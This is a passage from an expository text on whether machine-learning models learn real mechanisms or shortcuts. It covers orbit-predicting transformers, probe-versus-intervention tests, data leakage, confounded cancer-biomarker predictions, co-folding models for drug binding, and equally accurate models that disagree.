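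The networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed exactly the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Training on next moves rewards a network only for the distinctions that affect the next move, so this training did little to make it learn the rest of the board. Similarly, training the orbit network to predict positions would not make it learn forces if it could predict positions without them.

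The probe is less convincing as a guide to how useful a network is. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on new tasks about the Othello board, such as deciding which colour has more pieces. They give correlations between probe score and accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three tasks, but omit the signs. Recalculated from the published scores of the ten networks, the correlations are the same size but negative, so networks with higher probe scores did worse. This is largely because of one untrained network with an extreme score. Training on Othello games improved accuracy on all three tasks for every type of network. The transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces rose from 75% to 96%. It had clearly learned a good deal about the board, even though its bias on small random tasks did not follow the board closely.

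### Changing what the network prefers

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network failed and found three causes in its design.

The first was the 7,000 bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so before training, the lists for neighbouring positions are no more related than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover the coordinates from these lists in the trained network that Vafa's team had released, but the R² was only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, and a network without accurate positions can hardly work out distances, let alone forces. Fewer bins or more data helped, but Liu and colleagues chose to feed in the coordinates as continuous numbers.

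Continuous coordinates caused a second problem. When the network predicted many steps in a row, each error fed into the next prediction, and simulated planets crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With a moderate amount of noise, the continuous version predicted better than the binned version with every amount of training data tested.

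The third change concerned how far back the network could look. Newton's laws link acceleration to position, so two recent positions are enough to predict the next one. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

and the acceleration points toward the sun with size GM/r², where M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The simulations used GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. For a planet at distance 1, continuing in a straight line would miss the next position by about 0.04, and the acceleration supplies exactly that correction. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force if it is to predict well, whereas a network that sees 100 can fit the curve.

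Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths, the number of past positions each network was given. They then fitted linear formulas to each network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while processing an input, to see which quantities they could recover.

| | Sees 2 past positions | Sees 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
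| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error when predicting the orbit | higher | lower |

The last row matters most for anyone judging a published model. The more accurate network encodes ellipses and represents forces only roughly, so choosing by prediction error would have kept the model that was further from the mechanism. No amount of held-out data from the same kinds of orbit would have revealed this. Liu and colleagues suggest that this network predicts better because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two nearby points.

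The recipe may not carry over to the original problem. Every orbit in these simulations had the same GM, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied between systems. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction but not the strength of the star's pull, so a network limited to two would lack the information it needs. The bias toward short contexts worked partly because the researchers knew that Newton's equation requires only two positions and had fixed everything else it depends on.

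Newer experiments also find that a model can predict positions more accurately without following physical laws more closely. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer on single-planet systems and tried several ways of adding physical structure. One addition, which computed how bodies move relative to each other, cut the squared position error from 0.20 to 0.06 squared Earth–sun distances. But the predicted planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more with the addition (0.61) than without it (0.45). The researchers also fine-tuned their networks on 25 force measurements per orbit and scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The plain network scored 0.34, and the best of nine versions scored 0.54.

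### Supplying part of the mechanism

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did recover Newton's law of gravitation, using a network that had much of Newtonian mechanics built into it. They used 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database. A graph network linked every pair of bodies and learned one function for the force between any two. Its design made the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. It also applied the second law, adding up the forces on each body and dividing by an adjustable number, the body's mass, to get the acceleration. They rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not favour any direction in space.

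They then applied symbolic regression to the learned force function. Among more than a hundred million candidate formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravity. The team replaced the network's force function with this formula and estimated the masses again, which reduced the average error from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network did.

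Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only because of these built-in assumptions. The experiment cannot support Newton's second and third laws, because the network had no way to break them. The result is still not circular, because the researchers did not build in that the force weakens with the square of the distance or that it depends on the product of the masses. The network learned both from the data. The mass estimates are the strongest evidence, since the researchers could check them against values the network never received. These estimates were poor for bodies that barely affect anything else, such as small outer moons, as one would expect if the network was measuring gravity. However, NASA calculates the positions used in the experiment by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so the data were cleaner than raw measurements and already reflected the known physics.

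Few other fields have laws this reliable to build in. The pneumonia researchers, for example, had no equivalent of Newton's third law to give their models. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) use the orbit results to argue that researchers should encourage a model to organise itself around mechanisms during training, because they cannot count on extracting mechanisms afterwards. The orbit experiments support the claim about extraction better than the recommendation about training, since Liu and colleagues' relatively mild biases worked only in a simplified setting, and fully recovering a law needed much stronger ones. When a model reveals a mechanism, it is therefore worth listing what its designers built in and attributing only the rest to the data.

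### Reading a quantity out of a network is not proof that the network uses it

The evidence for forces in Liu and colleagues' networks came from linear probes, formulas that recover a quantity from a network's activations. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) use such probes to dispute the original negative result, arguing that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning greatly changed the network's deeper layers. The network stopped relying on quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and came to rely on constants such as mass. This fits the three laws that contain a mass but no distance. In tests on orbits and simulated fluids, probes on the unchanged networks gave values that correlated above 0.90 with the true physical quantity in the good cases, while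 adapting the networks for the test could lower the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem better than it is. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted badly, the fine-tuned versions still gave accurate answers about energy.

A probe that recovers force from a network's activations is a serious objection to treating poor force predictions after fine-tuning as proof that the network contains no information about force. It does not show that the network used that information to predict orbits. A probe is a regression, and its success shows an association between the activations and the quantity. Activations carry a great deal of information about the input, some of which has no effect on the output. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the force is a fixed function of the planet's position, so a probe might recover it from activations that only describe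 the position in enough detail.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by intervening on the network, which is much easier than intervening on a patient. They change the activations that supposedly represent the quantity, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as expected.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this with the language model Llama-2-7B. They collected the model's activations for 8,000 people born in the twentieth century and fitted an ordinary regression to predict each person's birth year from the activations. The regression defines a direction in the activations along which birth year appears to increase. They then took one person, say someone born in the 1920s, and replaced the activations along that direction with those of someone born in the 1980s. If the model used this direction, its answer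 should have moved toward the 1980s.

They compared this with a probe fitted by ridge regression and with a direction trained specifically to change the model's answer. The second column shows the probe's error, scaled so that always guessing the average year would score 1. The third shows the average squared distance, in decades, between the model's answer after the swap and the second person's decade.

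| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | 13.7 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained to change the answer | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Ordinary regression predicted birth year most accurately on the data it was fitted to, but changing the activations along its direction did not change the answer. Changing them along the direction with the largest prediction error changed the answer most.

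The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If the directions in the activations are uncorrelated with each other, the weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance of the direction + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 2, and ignores one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, which could easily arise by chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 for the used direction and 10 for the ignored one. With λ/n = 0.01, they are 0.50 and 0.10. In the earlier ridge example, a penalty moved credit from a cause to an input with no effect. Here it does the opposite, because the ignored direction hardly varies.

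Testing on new data does not always catch the problem. It would have warned a careful analyst in the names experiment, where the error of the ordinary regression rose to 0.38 on a held-out fifth of the names. But Emneby and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a simple random process, and the ordinary regression predicted the target on held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. Changing the activations along the ordinary regression's direction still had almost no effect.

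A probe can also fail to find information that a network uses, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the network ignores something. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in images. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the activations for a single object more than 90% of the time, but swapping those activations between images didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same swap did change the answer.

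Tests of this kind on physics give mixed results. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 transformers of different sizes to infer a multiplier w from examples of y = w·x and apply it to a new x. Position determines acceleration in a frictionless spring in the same way. They then altered the networks' activations to set w to 0.5. This worked fully in 4 networks, partly in 5 and not at all in 16, though some of the smaller networks did not seem to encode w. Fear (2025), in *Physics Steering*, found directions in the activations of a much larger physics model that add or remove vortices in a simulated fluid. Directions from one physical system also worked in others.

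A good intervention includes a control. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes pushing the activations of video-generating models so that a rolling ball goes right instead of left. As a control, the researchers pushed the activations leftward for balls that already rolled left, and this never made one roll right. Without this control, a change in the output might only mean that the researchers had disrupted the network. Emneby and colleagues also warn that forcing activations to values that never occur naturally can set off calculations the network does not normally perform, so they copied values from real inputs.

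Liu and colleagues could run such a test on their two-position network. Under Newton's equation with a time step of 0.2, raising the encoded acceleration by 0.5 should move the predicted next position by 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.02 in the direction of the change. A shift of that size would be much stronger evidence that the network calculates with forces than an R² of 0.999. If the prediction didn't change, the forces would be a by-product that the network doesn't use to predict positions.

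Even a successful intervention is an experiment on the network. As Posner and colleagues write, interpretability research studies the model and not the world. Suppose the pneumonia researchers had altered the activations that encode asthma in one of their neural networks and the predicted risk had changed. They would have shown that the network uses asthma to predict death, but not whether asthma protects anyone. With orbits, researchers can compare the network's rule with a law that physicists established independently. No such law exists for most findings, so the evidence about the cause has to come from the data and from experiments on the world.

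## Checking whether the model used a shortcut in the data

Where there is no established law to compare a model with, the next step is to examine the data it learned from. A model may score well by using a shortcut, and neural networks are especially prone to this because they tend to learn simple patterns. To look for a shortcut, an analyst needs a guess about how the model could get the right answer for the wrong reason, and an idea of what the results would look like if it had. It makes sense to start with the shortcuts that are easiest to rule out.

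### Test cases that leaked into training

A held-out score shows how a model does on new cases only if the held-out cases really are new to it. Data leakage breaks that condition. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews from 17 fields that together identified 294 affected papers. They also reexamined civil war prediction, where political scientists believed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. Every paper in their review that made this claim failed to reproduce because of leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantively better. Their running list of affected papers, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility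 Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

Leakage can be as simple as duplicate records appearing in both the training set and the test set. It is subtler when the two sets contain different images of the same patient. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that had this flaw but claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. Splitting the data by patient instead of by image prevents this.

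Leakage can also happen before anyone trains a model. Suppose an analyst has measurements of 10,000 genes for each of 100 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease. The analyst keeps the 20 genes that correlate most strongly with the disease across all 100 patients. Those 20 will seem to predict the disease in the test patients too, because the analyst used the test patients' data to choose them. The analyst should have set the test patients aside before choosing the genes.

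An input can also reveal the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that used blood-pressure drugs as an input to predict high blood pressure. No statistical test flags an input like this, so someone who knows the subject has to go through the inputs and consider what a doctor would know at the time of the prediction.

Leakage shows up as a drop in the model's score when the analyst splits the data properly and retrains. *bioLeak* (2026), which introduces a software package for biomedical data, measures this drop by comparing a leaky version of an analysis with one guarded against it. It also warns that leakage leaves little trace in the usual summary of a model, so readers of a published paper have to check how the researchers split the data.

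Models that predict how tightly a drug binds to a protein are commonly trained on the PDBbind database and tested on the CASF benchmark. According to *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, data leakage between the two had severely inflated the models' scores. When the researchers removed the overlap and retrained the leading models, the scores dropped substantially.

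### Hospitals, scanners and batches

Splitting by patient still leaves cases in the training and test sets that share a hospital, a scanner or a laboratory batch (samples processed together). Kapoor and Narayanan cite work by Zech and colleagues in which models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital did not generalize to another, because the two hospitals produced images in slightly different ways.

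Suppose a team pools 500 chest X-rays from a referral hospital, where 60% of the patients have pneumonia, with 500 from a clinic, where 10% do. A network that recognised only the scanner, and rated every image from the referral hospital as high-risk, would flag 300 of the 350 pneumonia cases (86%) and clear 450 of the 650 others (69%). The AUC of a yes-or-no score is the average of those two percentages, so this network would have an AUC of 0.77 without using any information about the lungs. As with any confounding, splitting the pooled images at random into training and test sets would not remove the problem.

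Scoring each hospital separately would reveal this shortcut. The network gives every image from one hospital the same rating, so its AUC within either hospital is 0.5. The other standard check is to test the network on a hospital left out of training. A large drop in AUC there suggests a shortcut, but it is less specific evidence, because the new hospital may also have different patients or a scanner that blurs a real sign of disease.

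Some analysts train a second model to predict which hospital an image came from. If it succeeds, the images contain information about the hospital. As with the probes on the orbit networks, this doesn't show that the diagnostic model uses that information.

### Labels that go together

A possible shortcut is harder to identify when it is another medical fact about the patient than when it is the hospital or scanner. Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tumour, and laboratories test the same tumours for biomarkers, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Several groups have trained networks to predict the biomarkers from images of the slices alone, which would be faster and cheaper than laboratory testing. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) investigated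 whether such networks detect the biomarker itself or something that accompanies it.

The researchers used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Before testing any network, they used odds ratios to measure how strongly the biomarkers were associated in each collection of patients. An odds ratio is the odds of one biomarker in tumours that have a second one, divided by its odds in tumours that lack the second. A ratio of 1 means no association. If 60% of tumours with the second biomarker have the first, compared with 10% of tumours without it, the odds are 1.5 and 0.11, and the ratio is 13.5.

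Many pairs of tumour features were strongly linked. Colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, often carry a mutation in the BRAF gene, while other colorectal tumours rarely do. A network could therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by detecting the instability. According to the replies to reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), confusing the two would matter in the clinic because the instability predicts a good response to immunotherapy, while doctors treat BRAF mutations with different drugs.

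The team trained networks of several designs, including one that weighs patches of the slide by importance and one that treats the slide as a graph of connected regions. To check whether the problem was specific to those designs, they added TITAN, a large model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathologists' reports. They also trained networks to predict several biomarkers at once, in case this helped to separate the biomarkers. The same weaknesses appeared in all of these models.

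### A baseline that sees only the suspect variable

One quick check is to build a second model that uses only the suspect variable. Dawood and colleagues mainly suspected tumour grade, a rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope, which pathologists already assign. If a network trained on whole slides barely outperforms a model given only the grade, there is little evidence that the network has found anything else.

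For certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for grade alone, according to the University of Warwick press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. On those tasks, the images could add at most about five points to the score from grade alone, and some of that gain may come from other shortcuts, such as the tumour's total number of mutations.

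A baseline that uses only the grade can score close to the network even if the network does not rely on grade, because two models can reach similar scores using different information. A more direct test compares a model given the grade with one given both the grade and the network's output. If the second does no better, the network adds nothing to the pathologist's grade, whatever features it is detecting. For photographs and scans, an equivalent baseline is a network trained on the images with the object of interest blanked out.

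### Accuracy where the suspect variable is constant

A network that has learned only to recognise high-grade tumours cannot rank tumours of the same grade. The arithmetic from the X-ray example also applies here. In the table, half of the tumours in each collection are high-grade, and the network detects grade perfectly but cannot detect the mutation.

| Collection | Mutation rate, high-grade | Mutation rate, low-grade | AUC, all tumours | AUC within one grade |
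|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for training | 60% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| New, with a stronger link | 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| New, with no link | 35% | 35% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The middle row shows why a good score on an outside collection is not enough to rule out a shortcut. The network scores better there than on its original collection, although it still detects only grade. Dawood and colleagues make the same point about their own results, where scores on outside patients could rise or fall with the strength of the link between a biomarker and grade among those patients.

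Their networks did better than the one in the table, but their accuracy still fell within subgroups. The figures below are AUCs from Nature Biomedical Engineering's file of reviews and replies. TP53 is a gene that is mutated in many cancers, and breast cancers that have the oestrogen receptor are more likely to respond to hormone treatment. TCGA and CPTAC are collections of tumour data, and the endometrial networks were trained on TCGA.

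| What the model predicted | All patients | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, endometrial cancer, TCGA, one biomarker at a time | 0.83 | 0.77 (high-grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, TCGA, several biomarkers at once | 0.86 | 0.77 (high-grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, CPTAC, one biomarker at a time | 0.61 | 0.53 (high-grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, CPTAC, several biomarkers at once | 0.74 | 0.60 (high-grade) |
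| TP53, breast cancer, separate models for each grade | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |

The drops persisted in an analysis restricted to the 717 White patients, which was done because a reviewer suspected that differences between populations explained the drops.

One network's AUC for predicting TP53 mutations in high-grade endometrial tumours was 0.70 in TCGA but only 0.36 in new patients from CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more frequent among high-grade tumours in TCGA and less frequent among them in CPTAC. That can't be the whole explanation, because a network that detected only grade would have an AUC of 0.5 among tumours of the same grade, however common the mutation was. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests that the network relied on another feature that varies among high-grade tumours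 and correlates positively with the mutation in TCGA but negatively in CPTAC. Chance may also have contributed if the subgroup was small.

Performance can also drop within subgroups for reasons other than a shortcut. A model trained on one grade has fewer patients to learn from. And if a mutation itself makes tumours more abnormal, grade partly reflects the mutation, so holding grade constant removes some of the real signal along with the shortcut. It isn't clear from Dawood and colleagues' results how much of each drop comes from this. Chance is easier to check for, using a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the subgroup labels among the patients many times and counts how often the shuffled groups produce a drop as large as the real one.

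Dawood and colleagues conclude that these networks cannot yet replace molecular tests but can, with caution, help doctors decide which patients to test. They think predicting a biomarker without confounding will require models that learn causal relationships between biomarkers and tissue. In their view, more data of the same kind would not be enough, because the data would have to include nearly every combination of biomarkers for a network to separate them.

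### Inputs altered so that the mechanism cannot work

Subgroups are useful only if somebody recorded the suspect variable. Another approach is to alter the input so that the supposed mechanism cannot operate, and check whether the prediction changes. Shuffling the digits in the images of stacked digits and vehicles was a test of this kind.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) applied the idea to drug discovery. Co-folding models take a protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, the ligand, and predict the shape of the protein with the ligand attached. AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of ligands in a standard benchmark within 2 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 38% for the best earlier method. This accuracy might mean that the models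 have learned the forces that hold a ligand in place, such as the attraction between opposite charges.

The main test case was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the enzyme hold ATP's negatively charged tail in the binding pocket. The researchers changed all 11 amino acids that touch ATP and gave the altered sequence to four models (AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1). They also ran physical simulations of each version to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

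| Change to the 11 amino acids | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All four put ATP in the right place, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms |
| All replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All four kept ATP in the pocket in much the same position |
| All replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0.00 | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside; the other two shifted it but still favoured the pocket |
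| Each replaced by an amino acid of very different size and polarity | 0.00 | All four still put ATP in the original pocket |

Masters and colleagues designed the glycine change to remove what drives binding, but ATP still stayed bound 42% of the time in simulation, so a model that leaves ATP in the pocket is not badly wrong. The evidence against the models comes from the other two changes, where the pocket had no room for ATP or repelled it. Several of the models' predictions for those changes had overlapping atoms.

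The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on a complex it did not include, a drug-like inhibitor bound to another enzyme, MEK1. Three of the models kept the inhibitor in nearly the same position through all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered enzyme. The team then applied the changes to 285 complexes with AlphaFold3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the model had placed 78% of ligands correctly before any change, and 42% to 52% were still in the original position afterwards, so a high score did little to rule out this error.

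Altering the ligand gave more mixed results. The researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and removes its ability to form hydrogen bonds with its enzyme. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition, and Masters and colleagues say it responded as expected. But in their own simulations the sugar was still bound 81% of the time at that point, and this fell to 6% only with the second methyl group, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it too early. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out gradually, and Boltz-1's predictions were the slowest to change. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the molecule out once the charge reached +3. The other two models' predictions hardly changed.

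Masters and colleagues trace the behaviour to the models' inputs. Most co-folding models search databases for related sequences and known structures and use the results to predict the shape. Changing 11 amino acids leaves the rest of the sequence intact, so the search very likely returns the same relatives, all of which hold ATP in that pocket. The shortcut is the association between a protein family and where its ligands sit.

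No natural protein has a pocket like the altered ones, and a model that outputs a position for every atom has to put the ligand somewhere even when it doesn't bind. But the models could have placed ATP anywhere on the enzyme's surface instead of in the blocked pocket.

### Why the same kind of model did well on Mac1

A year later, co-folding models did well in a large test on an unaltered protein, Mac1, which is part of the virus that causes COVID-19 and a target for antiviral drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1. The structures were unpublished, so the models could not have trained on them. For 489 ligands, the structure was clear enough to check predictions. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured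 position, and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a docking program that fits each ligand into a fixed protein structure using a physics-inspired score, placed 40%.

Both results can be true because they come from tests of different claims. Every ligand in the Mac1 set binds in the active site of a protein for which up to 326 ligand structures were public before the models' training cutoffs. The ligands all sit there in roughly the same orientation, so a model that relies on this pattern will be right. Masters and colleagues deliberately broke the pattern. AlphaFold3 may have relied on it for Mac1, because it often placed ligands correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Some ligands make part of the protein twist or swing open, and AlphaFold3 predicted only 4 of 19 twisted shapes and none of 20 open ones.

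Kim and colleagues tested for memorisation by checking whether AlphaFold3 did better on ligands similar to those in its training data. It didn't, which is good evidence that it was not simply copying known ligands. But all 489 cases used the same protein, so the test could not show what happens with an unfamiliar one. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes a study by Škrinjar and colleagues that varied how similar the protein, binding site and ligand were to the training data. Success fell almost linearly as similarity fell.

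Walters also describes a natural version of the altered-pocket test. Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca compared the main binding site of 16 proteins with a second site elsewhere on each protein. The models often put ligands that belong in the second site into the main one. Walters suggests that the many training structures with an occupied main site may outweigh the few with an occupied second site.

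Mac1 also could not test whether a model can tell binders from non-binders. For that, Kim and colleagues used molecules that laboratories had tested against three other proteins after docking programs had picked them out. The AUCs for separating binders from the rest were:

| Protein | Molecules tested (binders) | Docking score | AlphaFold3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
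| σ2 receptor | 506 (201) | 0.788 | 0.561 | 0.838 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 (247) | 0.765 | 0.605 | 0.681 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 (205) | about 0.71 | 0.464 | about 0.71 |

AlphaFold3's confidence was nearly useless for two of the three proteins. Kim and colleagues caution that docking had an advantage because it had chosen most of the molecules. Even so, the pattern fits models that are good at placing a ligand in a known pocket but much less reliable at predicting whether it would bind at all. A chemist improving a series of known Mac1 inhibitors can use the predicted positions with some confidence, but the 70% is not evidence that AlphaFold3 has learned why ligands bind.

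### What a pass leaves open

These checks can only find shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. The asthma finding would probably have passed most of them. Nothing suggests that it came from duplicated patients. If hospitals everywhere sent asthmatics to intensive care, the association would remain after holding out any one hospital. It would also remain after splitting patients by age or sex. Nobody had proposed a way for asthma to protect the lungs, so there was no mechanism to block. Comparing patients who received the same treatment could have caught the shortcut, but the model had no input for treatment.

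Splitting patients by a recorded variable is a rough way to adjust for confounding. Like any adjustment, it doesn't remove the effect of an unrecorded common cause, such as Z in the earlier worked example, which remains in every subgroup.

Passing an altered-input test is stronger evidence because it shows that a model's predictions respond to a change as the mechanism requires. Like the interventions on networks, though, it tests only the model. If a co-folding model placed ATP outside every blocked pocket, chemists would have better reason to trust its other predictions, but they would still have to measure in the laboratory whether a particular drug binds.

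## Comparing equally accurate models and reading feature importance

Most checks for shortcuts require an analyst to suspect a particular variable first. Without a suspected variable, the analyst can train many models on the same data, keep those that predict about equally well, and compare what they imply about the cause in question. If the implications differ, the data are not enough to tell which is right, and the published model's result depends partly on arbitrary choices made in training.

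### Many models with the same score

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, describes two forms. Different algorithms trained on the same data can predict equally well while relying on different inputs. A single algorithm can also pick different inputs after a small change in the data or settings, especially when many inputs are correlated. Del Giudice cites a comparison of 179 classification algorithms on 121 datasets, in which dozens of algorithms scored within a narrow margin of each other on the vast majority of datasets.

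The earlier ridge example, in which x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and only x1 affects y, is simple enough to calculate how far such models can disagree. Add random noise with variance 1 to y, so that no model can have an average squared error below 1, and count a linear model as equally accurate if its error is at most 1.015. A model with coefficients b1 and b2 has the error

1 + (b1 − 1)² + b2² + 1.8 × (b1 − 1) × b2

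For any given b2, the error is smallest when b1 = 1 − 0.9·b2, which leaves 1 + 0.19·b2². The limit of 1.015 therefore allows every b2 from −0.28 to +0.28, so some equally accurate models imply that raising x2 would raise y, and others imply that it would lower y. The data constrain the joint effect of x1 and x2 much better than their separate effects. When both rise by one unit, all of these models predict a rise in y between 0.87 and 1.13, and the true rise is 1. The range for b2 widens to ±0.87 at a correlation of 0.99 and shrinks to ±0.12 with no correlation.

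D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They repeatedly trained large models on photographs, medical images, language and patient records, changing only details that nobody considers meaningful, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which measure accuracy on subgroups, on data from a different source, or on deliberately altered inputs. In every application, models with matching held-out scores behaved differently on the stress tests.

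D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a misleading association improves prediction, so every well-trained model uses it. The asthma pattern is a structural failure. Retraining the pneumonia model with a new seed would not have removed it, because asthma did predict survival in those hospitals. In an underspecified problem, a sound model can be as accurate as a flawed one, and which one training produces is arbitrary. Comparing retrained models can reveal underspecification, because their failures vary, but not a flaw they all share.

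### Collecting the models

The analyst first phrases the causal question as a prediction about an intervention, such as how much a patient's blood pressure would change if a doctor doubled the dose. Before training, they decide how close to the best test score a model must be to count as equally accurate. Van Aalst and colleagues recommend varying the starting weights, the architecture and the assumed form of each relationship, as well as the inputs where existing knowledge doesn't settle which variables affect which. The analyst then reports the range of answers across the equally accurate models instead of the best model's answer.

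The comparison has to cover what the models predict about the intervention. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a measure called ambiguity, the share of cases for which at least two of the equally accurate models give different predictions. Ambiguity can be low even when the models disagree about the cause, because it covers only cases like those in the data. For example, if x1 and x2 are both high or both low in most cases, two of the linear models above can give similar predictions for those cases but opposite predictions about raising x2 alone.

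McCormick (2026), in *Position*, ran a comparison of this kind on simulated data with 20 inputs. The outcome was sin(x1) + 0.1·x2 plus a little noise, and x2 was nearly a copy of x1. Ten neural networks, eight random forests and four boosted-tree models all had test errors between about 0.003 and 0.005. When McCormick varied x2 from −3 to 3 and held the other inputs fixed, the models' predictions diverged widely, although the true response is a straight line with a slope of 0.1. Their estimated slopes also varied enormously in some places, but this is less telling because trees predict in steps, so the slope measured across a tiny distance is either zero or huge.

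### Mendel's peas without the crosses

McCormick's main example is the pea experiment from which Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance. Mendel crossed plants that had wrinkled green seeds with plants that had round yellow seeds, and all the offspring were round and yellow. When he crossed these hybrids with each other, they produced round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green seeds in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel proposed that each plant carries two factors for shape and two for colour and passes on one of each at random. In his account, a round factor masks a wrinkled one, and a yellow factor masks a green one.

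A much cruder account gives the same ratio. It says that every seed, whatever its parents, is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4. Then 9/16 of seeds are round and yellow, 3/16 are round and green, and so on. The two accounts make different predictions for a testcross, in which a breeder crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled-green plant. That plant passes on only wrinkled and green factors, which don't mask the hybrid's, so each seed shows whatever it received from the hybrid. Mendel's rules therefore give each of the four types a probability of 1/4, while the crude account still gives round-yellow a probability of 9/16.

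McCormick trained small neural networks to predict the type of the offspring from the visible traits of the parents. One condition used 6,000 simulated offspring of hybrids crossed with hybrids. The other used 1,200 offspring from each of four kinds of cross, including the testcross, and labeled each record with the kind of cross. McCormick trained 60 networks per condition, differing only in their random seed, and had each predict the offspring of a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green plant. The near-best networks in the table are those whose test error (log loss) was within 0.01 of the best in the same condition. To measure disagreement, McCormick summed the absolute differences between each network's four probabilities and the average network's, then averaged these sums over the networks.

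| | Hybrid crosses only, no labels | Four kinds of cross, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among near-best networks | 0.095 | 0.029 |
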